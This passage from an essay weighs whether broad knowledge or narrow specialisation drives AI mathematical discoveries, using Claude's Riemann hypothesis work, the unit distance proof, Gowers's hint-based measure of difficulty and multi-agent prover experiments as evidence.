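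AI searches widely. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but Anthropic reports that it raised the share of zeta zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of Claude vet its approaches. The resulting paper (Claude, 2026) applies a theorem from linear algebra to the zeros. Shankar found a similar pattern in the unit distance model's written reasoning. The model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample, until it reached the crucial idea and worked it out methodically.

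But 650 ideas are very few by the standards of Deep Blue, which could examine that many chess positions in about three millionths of a second. The comparison is loose because an idea for a proof is much bigger than a chess position, but a system that can try only hundreds of ideas has to choose them well. Most of the October results didn't need enormous searches either. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. Navier–Stokes is closer to Deep Blue's large-scale search, since TechSpot reports that it cost millions of dollars in computing.

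Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, proposes a measure that brings search and knowledge together. He rates a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t ,$$

because an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possibilities, and thirty mean about a billion. Gowers thinks the unit distance proof needs fairly few. One of the first would be to look for a counterexample. He suspects that the 2010s proof of a closely related conjecture of Erdős's, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have needed many more.

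The number of hints depends on what the expert knows. Someone who knows only geometry would need a long explanation of number fields, while someone who knows both subjects might need one sentence. Each bit that knowledge saves halves the search, so ten bits cut it about a thousandfold. On this measure, knowledge of every field complements search by making it short enough to finish. Zador similarly says that search in mathematics runs wide as well as deep, and that only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all of them at once.

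A good reply to the precedent argument is to treat all of mathematics as one domain. Its results share a standard of proof, and a specialist trained on the whole mathematical literature, with no chemistry or law, might have found the same links. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with AlphaGo's famous Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. That comparison credits the machine with originality, but AlphaGo was also a narrow system. The unit distance proof supports keeping number theory and geometry in one system, but it provides little evidence about whether that system also needs to know biology.

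### Two provers exchanging messages

Suppose the work on the unit distance proof had been divided between one prover that knew only discrete geometry and another that knew only algebraic number theory. Communication between them would hardly have been an obstacle. The geometry in the proof is short, and the first prover would have had to send only a short request for an infinite sequence of number fields in which unique factorisation doesn't fail too badly and the same prime splits completely in every field. The second prover could have found such a sequence in the literature.

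But writing that request already takes a good deal of number theory. A geometry prover's more natural query would be whether some other number field gives a better grid than the Gaussian integers. According to Sawin's analysis, no fixed field gives a meaningful improvement, so the number-theory prover could correctly return "no", and the exchange might have ended there. The calculation behind that answer is more useful because it shows what would have to change. Sending only the answer would omit it, which is the loss Salahshour found when systems sent only their conclusions.

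A collection might have avoided the exchange by giving the whole problem to the number-theory prover, which would have needed little geometry. But a router would send a question about points in the plane to the geometry prover. The collection would have needed an orchestrator that identified a possible link between the fields, or one that sent every problem to every prover. Trying every combination of 35 fields and 4,000 problems would take 140,000 attempts, which would require a lot of compute but is possible, especially if most attempts fail quickly.

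Wood's opinion favours the collection of narrow systems. She believes that experts like the nine mathematicians, if brought together to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to look for one or to assemble such a group. On her account, separate specialists could have done the mathematics but lacked somebody to choose them and direct them to the problem. However, those specialists could learn from each other as they worked, which a narrow prover may not be able to do.

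The closest machine experiment, *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), replaced one long attempt with many agents that proposed strategies, criticized each other's proposals and combined those that survived. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system found the same central strategy for the unit distance problem within 15 rounds. This shows that agents can share the necessary ideas through written messages. But every agent was a copy of one general model that knew both fields, so any of them could have noticed the link.

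### Links between sciences

The patent dispute joins chemistry and law, which are much further apart than two branches of mathematics. A comparable case in science would be a model that explained a puzzle in biology with a mechanism from physics that biologists had overlooked, if an experiment then supported the explanation. In announcing the unit distance result, OpenAI said it expects the same abilities to be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine, but the evidence it offered came from mathematics.

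Of these results, the Navier–Stokes proof is the closest to physics, because the equations describe real fluids. It shows that the equations allow a fluid's speed to become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes it. Physicists had already translated the behaviour of fluids into mathematics, and the proof didn't require the model to do that or to measure anything.

Suspected links are also unusually quick to test in mathematics. A model can write out the argument, look for gaps, discard it and try another, as Claude did 650 times in August. A proposed link between physics and biology may take months of laboratory work to test, so a model could try far fewer of them. Wide knowledge might then matter more, since each guess would have to be better. But reading about both sciences might be less useful than it is in mathematics, where the literature contains everything needed to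 check the answer.
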